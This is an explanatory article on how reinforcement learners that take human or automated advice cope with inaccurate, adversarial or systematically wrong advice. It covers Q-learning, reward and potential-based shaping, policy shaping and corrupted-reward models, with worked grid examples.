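# How Advice-Taking Learners Cope with Wrong or Harmful Advice

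## Advice-taking learners and the ways advice can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores. This can be very slow because the program starts with no knowledge of the task. An old remedy is to let a person give it advice. In 1959 John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a system that could learn from what people told it. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) lists the five steps into which later researchers divided the process: receive the advice, represent it internally, convert it into a usable form, combine it with what the system already has, and judge its value.

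The *learner* is the program that takes advice while it learns from reward. The *adviser* is whoever or whatever gives the advice, which may be a person, another program, a camera with recognition software, or a language model. Advice is difficult for the learner to judge because advisers make mistakes, and a few may mean harm.

### Learning from reward on a four-by-four grid

In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz had a robot arm learn to pick up a cup. The gripper hovers over a table divided into a four-by-four grid, and the *state* is the cell under the gripper. The learner has five *actions*: move one cell north, south, east or west, or reach down and grasp. Each move earns a *reward* of −1. A grasp over the cup earns +100, and a grasp anywhere else earns −10. An episode (one attempt at the task) ends with a grasp or at a limit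 of sixteen actions, and reaching the limit also earns −10.

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that the learner uses to pick an action in each state. The optimal policy yields the most reward in the long run, which here means taking a shortest path to the cup and grasping it. The learner multiplies reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so later reward counts for a little less.

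Q-learning, the method underneath most of the work on advice, keeps a table of *Q-values*. A Q-value is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step the learner corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and the one based on the latest step, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference the learner adds to the old estimate.

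On the robot, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used α = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the table starts at zero, the first time the gripper closes on the cup, the entry for "grasp" in that cell becomes 100. The next time the learner moves into that cell from a neighbouring one, the entry for the move becomes −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89. A later move into the neighbouring cell from one step further out gets −1 + 0.9 × 89 = 79.1. Value spreads backwards from the cup one cell at a time, and only along routes the learner has tried.

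The learner has to *explore*, which means sometimes taking actions that look inferior. An ε-greedy learner usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. A softmax learner may choose any action, with a probability that rises steeply with the action's Q-value.

With enough exploration the table settles. For a cell diagonally south-west of the cup, away from the table's edge and with the time limit left aside, it ends up like this:

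| Action | Q-value |
| --- | --- |
| North | 79.1 |
| East | 79.1 |
| South | 62.2 |
| West | 62.2 |
| Grasp | −10 |

### Rule advice, action advice and evaluative feedback

*Rule advice* is a general statement of what to do under given conditions. On the grid it might be "if the cup is north of the gripper, move north". In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) gave such rules to simulated soccer players trying to keep the ball away from two opponents. One rule was to hold the ball if no opponent is within eight metres. The rule applied throughout training, but the players also learned from reward, so the researchers reasoned that advice did not have to be perfectly accurate.

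*Action advice* is a suggestion made before the learner acts and applies only to the current state, such as "go north now". *Evaluative feedback* is a label given after the learner acts, such as "wrong" when the learner has moved south.

The forms of advice differ in how much information they carry. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) count a suggestion of one of n actions as log₂ n bits, or about 2.3 bits for the robot's five actions, and a yes or no as one bit. To measure how well people give each form, they had twenty students, ten for each form, advise a learner on Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The students had half a second at each step to press a key. Action advice was almost twice as accurate as evaluative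 feedback.

*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) models its realistic advisers on a human trial with the same car task. Evaluative feedback in that trial came on 26.86% of steps and was right 48.47% of the time, overall about as accurate as a coin toss. Bignold and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is late feedback. A suggestion that arrives one step late usually still fits, because neighbouring states mostly share a best action, but an evaluation that arrives one step late is applied to a different action, and an untrained learner's actions are close to random. The students' feedback was also mostly positive, at 66.22% overall and at least 57% for every student.

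### Four faults and the traces they leave

The mildest fault is random inconsistency. *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, assumes an adviser who knows the right answer and a noisy channel that flips some of the labels. The *consistency*, C, is the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy. If the flips are independent, the learner can correct for them by collecting repeated labels. At C = 0.8, the majority of five labels on the same action is right 94% of the time. At C = 0.55, it is right only 59% of the time, so the learner needs many more labels. The learner can detect this fault without any reward, because the adviser gives contradictory labels for the same action in the same state.

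Systematic error leaves no such trace. The cup robot's adviser was a camera system that gave positive feedback whenever the gripper moved closer to the cup. The arm hid the cup completely in a quarter of the states and partly in another eighth, and in those states the system could mark good moves as bad. Repeating the advice does not reveal the error, because ten identical wrong labels look the same as ten identical right ones. The learner can discover it only by going against the label and observing the outcome.

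An adviser's average accuracy is also misleading when its errors are concentrated in particular states. An adviser that is always wrong in four cells and always right in the other twelve has an accuracy of 75%, but a learner that trusts it at 75% everywhere trusts it too much in those four cells and too little in the others. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues think such errors are common, and give the example of a teacher who does not understand a robot arm's joint limits and gives bad feedback only near them. The Mountain Car students' action advice was also worst in one region, the middle of the valley, where the best action changes and a late keypress does the most damage.

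When advice takes the form of a rule, a local error can spread to every state that meets the rule's condition. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learner had already reached near-optimal play in a simple version of the video game Kangaroo without help. The experimenters then gave it the harmless-looking advice "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" by raising the Q-value of climbing whenever the character stood on a ladder. The learner got stuck in a loop, climbing down so that it could climb up again. This happened partly because the experimenters added the rule as a standing bonus on the Q-value, and partly because the rule had no exception for a character who had just come down. Bignold and colleagues note that one-off action advice affects less of the learner's behavior because it applies to a single step.

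*Adversarial advice* aims to make the learner do as badly as possible. In the diagonal cell of the table above, a wrong suggestion picked at random from the three inferior actions costs 41 points on average. The worst suggestion, to grasp at nothing, costs 89. The simulated teacher in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) works this way. With a set probability it suggests the best action, and otherwise it suggests the one with the lowest Q-value. (The timing of its errors is still random, so it is a hybrid: adversarial in content, inconsistent in the way it repeats itself.)

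An adviser who is always wrong is useful, because the learner can reverse the advice. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, work with advisers who compare pairs of behaviours, and distinguish reliable advisers, whom the learner should trust, from noisy ones, who should get little weight, and systematically opposed ones, whose labels should be reversed. Reversal recovers all the information when there are two possible answers. With five actions, a suggestion that is reliably the worst rules out one and leaves four. A more dangerous adversary is right often enough to look reliable but systematically wrong in the few states where mistakes do the most harm.

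The last fault is that an adviser may know only one of several good solutions. In the diagonal cell, north and east are equally good, but an adviser who always goes north first will label east "wrong". Following this adviser loses no reward, so this is hardly a fault. It does create a mismatch between labels and outcomes, because a learner that goes east is told "wrong" but collects as much reward as ever. A learner that scores advisers by how often its own experience supports their labels could therefore come to distrust one whose every suggestion is optimal. Griffith and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by assuming that the human has a single optimal action in mind and adding a penalty of 10 to the environment's reward for the other optimal ones. This simplifies the mathematics, but it means they did not test an adviser who labels an equally good action "wrong".

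### Measuring help and harm

Robustness to bad advice only makes sense by comparison with a *baseline learner*, the same learner trained without advice, and it takes three measurements.

One measure of the harm from bad advice is the reward lost during training. Griffith and colleagues add up the reward over 300 episodes and score it relative to a baseline without advice, so zero means the advice made no difference and a negative score means the learner would have done better alone. Another measure is the quality of the final policy, which the total reward doesn't always reflect. A learner may lose reward to bad advice for its first hundred episodes and still reach an optimal policy, or it may do well early and end up in the Kangaroo loop.

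The remaining measurement is how much a learner protected against bad advice still benefits from good advice. Without it, the problem is trivial, because a learner that ignores all advice is perfectly robust. Protection can reduce the benefit of good advice. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR, a filter that revises feedback according to how episodes turn out. When all the feedback was correct, adding the filter to one existing method made it significantly worse at five of the ten trust settings they tried, and better at three.

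*Trust* is the weight a learner gives to advice. A learner that sets it wrongly may accept bad advice or reject good advice. Griffith and colleagues caused both errors by giving their learner a false value of C when the true value was 0.8. When it assumed 0.55, it hardly used the feedback, and its learning curves fell to about the baseline. When it assumed 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value in their two small games, but they warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy when feedback is scarce.

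Advice that overrates bad actions is easier to correct than advice that underrates the best one. *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) makes this precise for advice in the form of predicted Q-values. Its simplest case has one state, A actions with unknown average payoffs, and T tries. *Regret* is how much more the learner would have earned by always taking the best action. If the predictions are too high for some bad actions, the learner tries those actions, sees their real payoffs, and moves on, with regret that grows with the number of overrated actions. If every prediction is exact except the one for the best action, which is far too low, a learner that follows the predictions takes the second-best action forever, because its experience never contradicts them.

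Their remedy is to spend a share λ of the tries exploring without regard to the predictions. Leaving out logarithmic factors, regret under arbitrary predictions is then at most of order √(AT/λ). If the predictions do not underrate the best action, it is at most of order √(GT) + √(λAT), where G is the number of bad actions they overrate. With λ = 0.01 instead of 1, the worst-case bound is ten times larger, and the √(λAT) term, which remains even when the advice is good, is ten times smaller. A designer can choose λ, but in this algorithm improving one guarantee always worsens the other.

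Bignold and colleagues make the same point about action advice. If wrong advice steers the learner away from certain actions in advance, the learner may never find the optimal policy.

### Why the reward has to be right

Every check described so far relies on the environment's reward. The learner detects a misleading adviser when the advised actions earn less reward than others, which works only if the reward measures what the designers want.

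Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) drop that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the learner observes. Any such world has a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to compensate. The learner observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. But its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t over t steps, so a high total in one means a low total in the other. So if the corruption function could be anything, no learner's worst-case regret can be less than half the worst-case regret of the worst learner.

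In one example, a house robot gets maximum reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. It could bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out from its observations that the cake reward is corrupt and the shower reward is genuine.

Everitt and colleagues extend the argument to learners that can observe a state's reward from other states, for example through stories or a supervisor's evaluations. Without further assumptions, such a learner still cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one where everything is corrupt in a consistent way. But if it can observe a state's reward from somewhere known to be safe, it can believe that observation. If at most q states are corrupt, it can also take the majority value among more than 2q observations from different states as the true reward.

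Advisers can also supply the majority, but only if most of them are honest. Hosseini and colleagues have no reward from the environment, so they learn the reward itself from advisers' comparisons. These comparisons determine the reward only up to its sign, because they are equally consistent with reliable advisers and a good outcome or opposed advisers and a bad one. When most advisers were reliable, the method picked the correct sign in about 99% of synthetic tests.

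Most methods for learners with a single adviser make the simplifying assumption that the reward is correct. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues build this assumption into their formal model, adapted from the corrupt-reward model, by allowing only the feedback to be corrupted. Their model has an ordinary reward function R, a correct feedback function F* that would lead the learner to the optimal policy for R, and the feedback F that the learner receives, where F = Γ(F*) for some unknown corruption function Γ. The assumption was reasonable for the cup robot, because its gripper closes fully when it misses the cup and stops against the cup when it succeeds.

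A correct reward can arrive late. Before the first successful grasp, every move on the grid earns −1, whether towards the cup or away from it, so following good directions earns the same rewards as following bad ones. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues chose a sparse reward of this kind because people find it easy to specify and because feedback helps most when the reward gives little guidance along the way. But the learner then also has the least to check the feedback against. *Unverified advice* is advice whose worth the learner's own experience cannot yet confirm or refute, and all advice in the first episodes on the grid is of this kind.

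## Advice as a starting bias that reward can correct

The simplest way to handle unverified advice is to use it only as a starting bias. The learner begins with higher Q-values for the advised actions, or tries them first, and then learns from reward in the ordinary way. It doesn't need to estimate how reliable the adviser is. If the advice is bad, following it earns less reward than the Q-values predicted, so they fall until another action has a higher value.

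Reward can take several tries to correct bad advice. Suppose the adviser recommends an action whose true value is 0, and the learner starts with a Q-value of 10 for it. Another action has a Q-value of 5, which is correct. With a learning rate of 0.1, each try of the advised action removes a tenth of the error, so after n tries its Q-value is 10 × 0.9ⁿ. After six tries it is 5.31, and the learner still prefers the advised action. After seven it is 4.78, and the learner switches. Over those seven tries, the learner earned 35 points less than it would have earned from the other action.

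The size of the error matters less than the number of states. Each try reduces the Q-value by a fixed proportion, so starting at 100 instead of 10 raises the number of tries only from 7 to 29. A learner with a separate table entry for each state has to make its 7 tries in every state where the bad advice applies, so a rule that covers 100 states takes 700 tries.

In the opposite case, the adviser warns against an action that is really worth 10, so the learner starts it at 0, with the rival still at 5. Seven tries would again be enough, since they would raise the Q-value to 5.22, but a learner that always takes the best-looking action never makes them. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 and five actions picks the undervalued action on only 2% of its visits to the state, so it needs about 350 visits on average to try it seven times. The underrated best action in Golowich and Moitra's analysis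 poses the same problem, and a starting bias alone does not solve it.

### Rules inside a neural network

Larger tasks have too many states for a table. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) uses a neural network that takes a description of the current situation as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. A person watching the learner can type an instruction in a simple programming language at any point in training. The system translates the instruction into extra hidden units (units between the inputs and the outputs) and connects them to the network.

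One instruction from their test game was to move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. A new unit becomes active when both conditions hold, and its connection to the output raises the Q-value of moving east. A second unit becomes active if the first was active one step earlier and the learner has just moved east, and it raises the Q-value of moving north. The language also allows loops, such as pushing and moving east repeatedly until the way is no longer clear.

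The new connections are ordinary weights. After each step, the learning algorithm compares the predicted Q-value with what followed and adjusts the weights that contributed, including those that came from the advice. A rule that leads to lower rewards than predicted therefore loses influence. This can happen faster than in a table, because one connection serves every state that meets the rule's condition, so a bad result in one state weakens the rule in all of them. This helps when the rule is wrong everywhere, but if it is wrong in only a few states, the corrections also weaken it where it is right, until the network has learned the exceptions.

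The lecture slides *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (Nandivada, 2000) give results for the first version of the system, which Maclin and Shavlik published in 1994. In the game, the learner collects rewards on a 7×7 grid while avoiding or killing enemies, and an episode ends when an enemy catches it or after 500 steps. The learner trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four pieces of advice, and trained for 2,000 more. It then averaged a total reward of 1.72 to 2.01, depending on the advice, compared with 1.32 for a baseline learner that trained for 3,000 episodes without advice.

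Each piece of advice also changed the behaviour it was about. Advice on eliminating enemies raised the average number captured from 0.15 to 0.44, and advice on what to do when surrounded raised survival from 32.7 to 46.2 actions. Learners that received the advice after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes ended up with about the same reward.

These results are all for good advice. For bad advice, the plan was to let Q-learning "wash out" the rule, as Nandivada puts it. In *Paper Review #5*, a student review of the 1994 work, Gustafson (2000) reasonably worried that a network with advice might need more training than one without, because the extra units add weights to adjust. Maclin's 1995 doctoral thesis is the usual reference on how fast a learner recovers. Kuhlmann and colleagues cite it as saying that an agent "can recover reasonably quickly from poor advice", but this is weak evidence because the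 remark is secondhand and they give no figure for the speed.

Kuhlmann and colleagues kept the advice separate from the values their soccer players learned. When a rule's condition holds, an advice unit adds a fixed 2.0 to the value of the recommended action, or subtracts 2.0 for a warning. Training corrects the sum of the learned value and the advice. If holding the ball is really worth 12 seconds of play and the learned value is already 12, the sum is 14, so training lowers the learned value towards 10. For a learner that stores its values in a table, this is the same as starting the entry 2 points too high.

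The correction has to apply to the sum. If a learner adds the bonus only when choosing an action and leaves it out of the update, experience will never cancel the bonus, and the learner can get stuck, as the Kangaroo player did on its ladder.

Kuhlmann and colleagues ran five trials for each of their four rules. The rule to hold the ball when no opponent is near and the rule to pass into an empty quadrant of the field both improved play over no advice, and a rule about open passing lanes helped less. A warning against passing along the edges helped in perhaps one trial out of five. Players given two or more rules at once typically still did better than with no advice, but worse than with a single rule. The researchers suspect that rules recommending different actions cancelled each other out. None of the four rules was bad, so the players never had to unlearn one.

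### Rules as constraints that the learner may break

A second line of work from some of the same researchers treats a rule as a constraint on the Q-values, with a price for breaking it. In Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, the task is BreakAway, a piece of simulated soccer in which two attackers try to score against a goalie. An earlier form of the rules required the adviser to name a Q-value, for example "if you are within 15 metres of the goal and the angle past the goalie is at least 25 degrees, shooting is worth at least 1". Few people know what a Q-value of 1 means in practice. The newer form only asks which action is better: in the same situation, prefer shooting to passing. Formally, whenever the condition holds,

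Q(preferred action) − Q(other action) ≥ β

where β is a margin that the designer picks.

The learner fits its Q-values to batches of experience by minimising a sum of three costs:

model size + C × misfit to the data + μ × misfit to the advice

The model-size term keeps the solution simple. The last term uses *slack variables*, which measure how much the solution breaks each rule. They let the learner break a rule for a penalty of μ per point of violation, which it will do if the data justify the penalty. Without slack, the learner would have to follow every rule, even a wrong one.

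Whether the data override a wrong rule depends on the weights. Maclin and colleagues set C, the weight on the data error, to 100 divided by the number of examples, so the data term is 100 times the *average* error. They set the two penalties for breaking a rule to 10 and 100. In a simplified case, a wrong rule covers one action in one situation, and model size is ignored. Moving the Q-value one point away from the rule and towards the data then adds at least 10 in penalties and reduces the data term by 100 × f, where f is the share of examples from that situation. The data therefore override the rule only if the situation makes up more than a tenth of the learner's experience. More training doesn't help, because f stays about the same, so a wrong rule about a rare situation would survive indefinitely.

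In *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2009) removed this problem by letting μ shrink during training. They also made sure that the data could contradict the advice. A quarter of the examples in each fit were exploratory, meaning the learner had gone against its current policy, so that it would not forget how bad moves had turned out. When there weren't enough of these, the system created synthetic ones by scoring untried actions with the current model, but these can't contradict the advice because the model already contains it.

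They also tested deliberately bad advice. The learner first played KeepAway, where the aim is to keep the ball. The system extracted rules from that game about when passing works and gave them to a learner in BreakAway, now with three attackers against a defender and a goalie. People added rules about shooting and moving towards the goal. With this sensible advice, the learner did significantly better than the baseline over 25 runs. The researchers then reversed the inequalities in the human rules, so they recommended passing backwards, shooting from far away at a narrow angle, and moving around when close to the goal.

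With the reversed rules the gain was no longer significant, and Torrey and colleagues write that learning "is never impacted negatively". But they are comparing against a learner that had no help, while the learner with reversed rules still had the rules extracted from KeepAway. In a companion test with a different practice game, the extracted rules gave a significant gain even with no human additions. So the bad advice may have wiped out a gain the learner would otherwise have had. The curves also average each point over the previous 250 games, which would blur a short dip at the start, where bad advice should do the most damage.

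### Adding advice to the reward

*Reward shaping* adds the adviser's signal to the environment's reward, and the learner maximises the total. It works with any reinforcement learner, but it can change which policy is best. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

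In the cup robot example from the previous section, each move earns −1, grasping the cup earns 100, a missed grasp earns −10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose the adviser adds a bonus of 25 whenever the gripper moves closer to the cup. From the cell next to the cup, moving over it and then grasping it earns −1 + 25 + 0.9 × 100 = 114. If the gripper instead keeps moving over the cup and away again forever, it earns 24, −1, 24, −1 and so on. The discounted total is 121.6 (ignoring the limit on episode length), so the best policy is now never to pick up the cup.

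*Potential-based shaping* prevents this. The adviser assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how promising the state is. For a step from s to s′, the learner receives an extra reward of

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back brings a penalty of about the same size. If a cell's potential is −25 times its distance from the cup, moving over the cup from the next cell adds 0.9 × 0 + 25 = 25, as before. Moving away again adds 0.9 × (−25) − 0 = −22.5. A trip out from the cup's cell and back adds −22.5 + 0.9 × 25 = 0, so the learner gains nothing by repeating it.

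The same cancellation works along any path. Over n steps from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the episode ends, the convention is that the final state has potential 0. If it goes on forever, γⁿ shrinks to nothing. Either way what remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on anything the learner does. In the cell next to the cup, this is +25 for every behaviour:

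| From the cell next to the cup | Real reward | With plain bonus | With potential-based shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move over the cup and grasp | 89 | 114 | 114 |
| Move on and off the cup forever | −10 | 121.6 | 15 |
| Grasp at once and miss | −10 | −10 | 15 |

The last column is the first plus 25, so the ranking is the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding a potential-based reward never changes the optimal policy. This property, called *policy invariance*, holds even when the potential is badly chosen. If an adviser gave the highest potential to the corner furthest from the cup, the best policy would still be to fetch the cup.

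How does a learner recover from a misleading potential, then? In the same way as from a wrong starting Q-value, because the two are the same thing. Compare a learner that receives the extra reward F with one that receives only the real reward but starts each entry higher by Φ(s). For the first, the correction after a step is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

For the second, with Q(s, a) + Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a), it is

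r + γ · max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

These are equal, so given the same experience, the two tables always differ by Φ(s). That amount is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect how the actions compare, and an ε-greedy or softmax learner behaves identically in both versions. Potential-based shaping is therefore a starting bias added step by step, and the seven tries from the start of this section apply to it too.

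Wrong advice can still hurt performance during learning, even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko derive the potential from a symbolic plan for the task. They note that a learner with a wrong plan takes longer to find the optimal policy, and that in some cases it was better to discard all the prior knowledge even though only part of it was wrong. They therefore revise the knowledge during learning instead of relying on reward to overcome the errors.

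### Letting arbitrary advice fade

People find it awkward to provide a potential because their advice, such as "go north" or "wrong", is about actions. Extending the potential to state-action pairs allows for this, but it shifts each action's Q-value by a different amount, so the learner has to add the potential back when it chooses an action or it will choose wrongly. Turning a stream of human comments into such a function is harder still. Adding the comments directly to the reward is simpler, but it gives up policy invariance.

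*Policy-invariant explicit shaping* keeps arbitrary advice and gets the guarantee by other means. The learner maintains two sets of values. One is the usual Q, which learns from the environment's reward alone. The other, call it H, learns in the same way but from the adviser's signal, as if that were the reward. When the learner chooses an action it looks at

Q(s, a) + ξ · H(s, a)

where ξ is a weight that starts high and falls to zero over a set number of episodes. While ξ is large, the advice steers the learner's behaviour and so determines which parts of the task it gets to know. Once ξ reaches zero, only Q is left. The adviser's signal never entered Q, so there is nothing in it to unlearn.

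In the earlier example, the rival action has a Q-value of 5, the advised action has a Q-value of 0, and H favours the advised action by 10. The learner chooses wrongly as long as 10ξ is greater than 5. If ξ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 100 episodes, the learner chooses wrongly for 50 episodes, however quickly it finds out that the advised action is worthless. Reward would have corrected a starting Q-value after seven tries.

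The schedule can also discard good advice too early. If the learner first reaches a state in episode 101, the weight is already zero, and useful advice about that state has no effect. Advice given as a starting Q-value would still be there, since only experience in that state (or a similar one, if the learner generalises) can change it. Torrey and colleagues' shrinking μ has the same weakness as the decaying weight. A schedule protects the learner from bad advice that reward is slow to correct, but it also removes advice that the learner hasn't tested. A designer who can't predict how long testing will take has no obvious way to choose the schedule.

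Both kinds of shaping treat the adviser's signal as a sort of reward. Policy shaping instead treats feedback as evidence about which action is best, so Griffith and colleagues later compared it with reward shaping in versions of Pac-Man and Frogger.

### Advice about what to explore first

Advice can also change only the order in which the learner tries actions, without changing its Q-values. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, in *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an algorithm called R-MAX. An R-MAX learner builds a model of its environment by recording where each action leads and what reward it earns. It assumes that any action it has not yet tried in a state gives the highest possible reward, so in practice it keeps going to the nearest untried action until its model is complete.

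The advice is a formula in *linear temporal logic*, a language for statements about sequences of events. Its operators include "always", "eventually" and "next", so it can express advice like "eventually get the key, and after that eventually reach the door" or "never step on a nail". Software converts the formula into small automata (diagrams of stages joined by arrows), which track progress towards satisfying the advice during an episode. For the key-and-door formula, the automaton moves to the next stage when the learner reaches the key and stays there until the learner reaches the door.

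The learner also needs some idea of how to reach a key, so the researchers give it a rough estimate of how many steps will remain after each action. In their grid, this is the number of rows plus columns to the key, ignoring walls. If the learner is three cells to the left of the key, the estimate for moving right is 2, even if a wall is in the way.

With these pieces, the change to R-MAX is small. The learner heads for the untried action that seems closest to making progress on the advice, rather than for the nearest one, and uses distance to break ties. It skips any action that seems likely to violate the advice, unless every untried action within reach does, in which case it tries them anyway. The advice still applies after a violation, so a learner that has stepped on one nail keeps avoiding the others.

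So a warning only makes R-MAX try an action after the others. R-MAX treats every untried action as excellent, and the advice cannot change that. By contrast, the greedy learner at the start of this section never tried the action it was warned against.

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, the learner ends up with an optimal policy whatever the advice, if training is long enough. This is because one try is enough to learn exactly what an action does in a state. The learner keeps heading for untried actions as long as any are within reach, and there are finitely many, so eventually none are left within reach. Its model is then exact for everything it can reach, and it can calculate the best policy. The researchers expect a similar result for environments with chance in them, but do not prove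 it.

They tested this on a grid of 25 by 50 cells. The reward is −1 for each step, −10 for stepping on a nail, and +1,000 for reaching a locked door with the key. They ran 20 trials for each piece of advice, including deliberately misleading advice to go to every nail. Even the learners given the nail advice reached the optimal policy, though worse advice led to worse early policies.

Learners given good advice, such as "get the key" or "get the key and then go to the door", quickly found a decent policy, but they took longer to reach the optimal one than the learner with no advice, which had started poorly. The unadvised learner efficiently explores whatever is nearby, while the advised learner heads for the key and has to return later to explore what it skipped. The advised learner's first policy followed the advice in the fewest possible steps, but walked over nails to do it. If the advice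 had been a hard constraint, the shortest route that satisfied it would still have looked like success, which is why Toro Icarte and colleagues argue for treating even well-meant advice as guidance.

### The final policy, and everything before it

Policy invariance and the R-MAX theorem both concern the end of training, not how long it takes to get there. For R-MAX, one can calculate a crude upper limit on that time. The 25-by-50 grid has at most 2,500 states, counting whether the learner holds the key, and four actions in each, so there are at most 10,000 state-action pairs to try. Reaching each one takes at most 2,500 steps, which gives a limit of 25 million steps. The experiment ran for only about 20,000, so the limit is useless in practice.

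Toro Icarte and colleagues also generated ten harder maps, each with four rooms in a row and scattered nails, walls and holes. Falling into a hole carries a penalty of 1,000 and ends the episode. In 50,000 steps the learner without advice never reached the last door, although in a deterministic world it was guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. Advice to collect keys and go to doors didn't help by itself, because the learner always fell into a hole first. Advice to avoid holes and nails worked better, and the two together worked best. A learner with a limited number of steps can therefore fail the whole task if it discards good advice.

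The seven-tries estimate is also too low when bad advice covers neighbouring states. Suppose the bad advice in each of two states is to cross to the other. Crossing earns nothing, but the learner starts with a Q-value of 10 for it. Each state also has an action that earns 5 and ends the episode, and the learner values that one correctly. The learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor 0.9. When the learner crosses, it updates its Q-value using the best Q-value on the other side, which is also too high, so the first try lowers it only from 10 to 9.9. A learner that always takes the best-looking action crosses back and forth 66 times before either Q-value drops below 5. Because each wrong value slows the correction of the other, an adversary who picked the states would do well to pick adjacent ones.

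Besides the delay, the learner can do harm along the way. The proof for R-MAX works because the learner tries every reachable action at least once, including stepping into every hole from every side. This uses up some episodes in a simulator but may destroy a physical robot. A good adviser's warning puts those steps last, but the theorem covers only a learner that eventually takes them.

The grid experiments also leave this harm out of the score. Every 100 training steps, the researchers scored the best policy the learner could calculate from what it knew. Nails the learner stepped on while exploring didn't count, so the advice to visit every nail looks less harmful in the results than it was in training.

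## Policy shaping: weighing feedback by an assumed error rate

Griffith and colleagues weight feedback by how often the adviser is right, instead of fading the weight on a schedule that is the same for good and bad advisers. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each "right" or "wrong" label as evidence about which action is best. The strength of that evidence depends on the consistency C, the probability that a label is correct. Advise uses the labels only to change the probabilities with which the learner picks its actions, and keeps them out of the Q-values.

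### From labels to probabilities

Suppose an adviser has given an action u "right" labels and v "wrong" ones in some state. If the action is optimal, every "right" is correct and every "wrong" is an error, so the probability of getting these labels is proportional to C^u × (1 − C)^v. If the action is not optimal, the "right" labels are the errors, and the probability is proportional to (1 − C)^u × C^v. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the action is optimal as the ratio of the two:

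odds = [C / (1 − C)]^Δ, where Δ = u − v

Written as a probability, this is C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ). Only Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, matters, so ten "right" labels and seven "wrong" ones count the same as three "right" labels alone.

| Net "right" labels | C = 0.55 | C = 0.7 | C = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.646 | 0.927 | 0.985 |
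| 10 | 0.882 | 0.9998 | 0.999999 |

At C = 0.8, each net "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is good by 4. At C = 0.55 it multiplies them by only 1.22, so the learner needs 21 more "right" than "wrong" labels to be as confident as it would be with 3 more at C = 0.8. That takes about 210 labels, because an adviser who is right 55% of the time gives only ten more correct labels than incorrect ones in every hundred. At C = 0.5 the multiplier is 1 and labels have no effect. Below 0.5 it is less than 1, so a "right" counts against the action, and the learner reverses the labels of an adviser who is usually wrong, as long as C is set correctly.

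In the experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the adviser has only one optimal action in mind per state, so a "right" for one action is also a "wrong" for all the others. An action's weight is then C^Δ for its own labels, multiplied by (1 − C)^Δ for the labels on each other action. Dividing out the factors that all the actions share leaves [C / (1 − C)]^Δ, or 4^Δ at C = 0.8. If the cup robot has three net "right" labels for moving north and none for its other four actions, the weights are 64, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and it would move north 94% of the time based on the feedback alone.

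The last step is to multiply these weights by the learner's own policy and rescale the products to add up to 1. For the learner's own policy, Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a bell curve for each Q-value instead of a single number. The learner repeatedly draws a value from each curve and counts how often each action has the highest value. Suppose this gives east 60% and the other four actions 10% each. With three net labels for north at C = 0.8, the learner goes north 88% of the time. At C = 0.55, it goes north only 17% of the time and still mostly goes east.

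A learner with no experience has no preference among actions, so in the first episodes the labels alone determine which actions it favors. Advise therefore uses good advice before the learner can check it. The learner's trust in that advice comes entirely from C, which the designer has to supply.

### Tests with a simulated teacher

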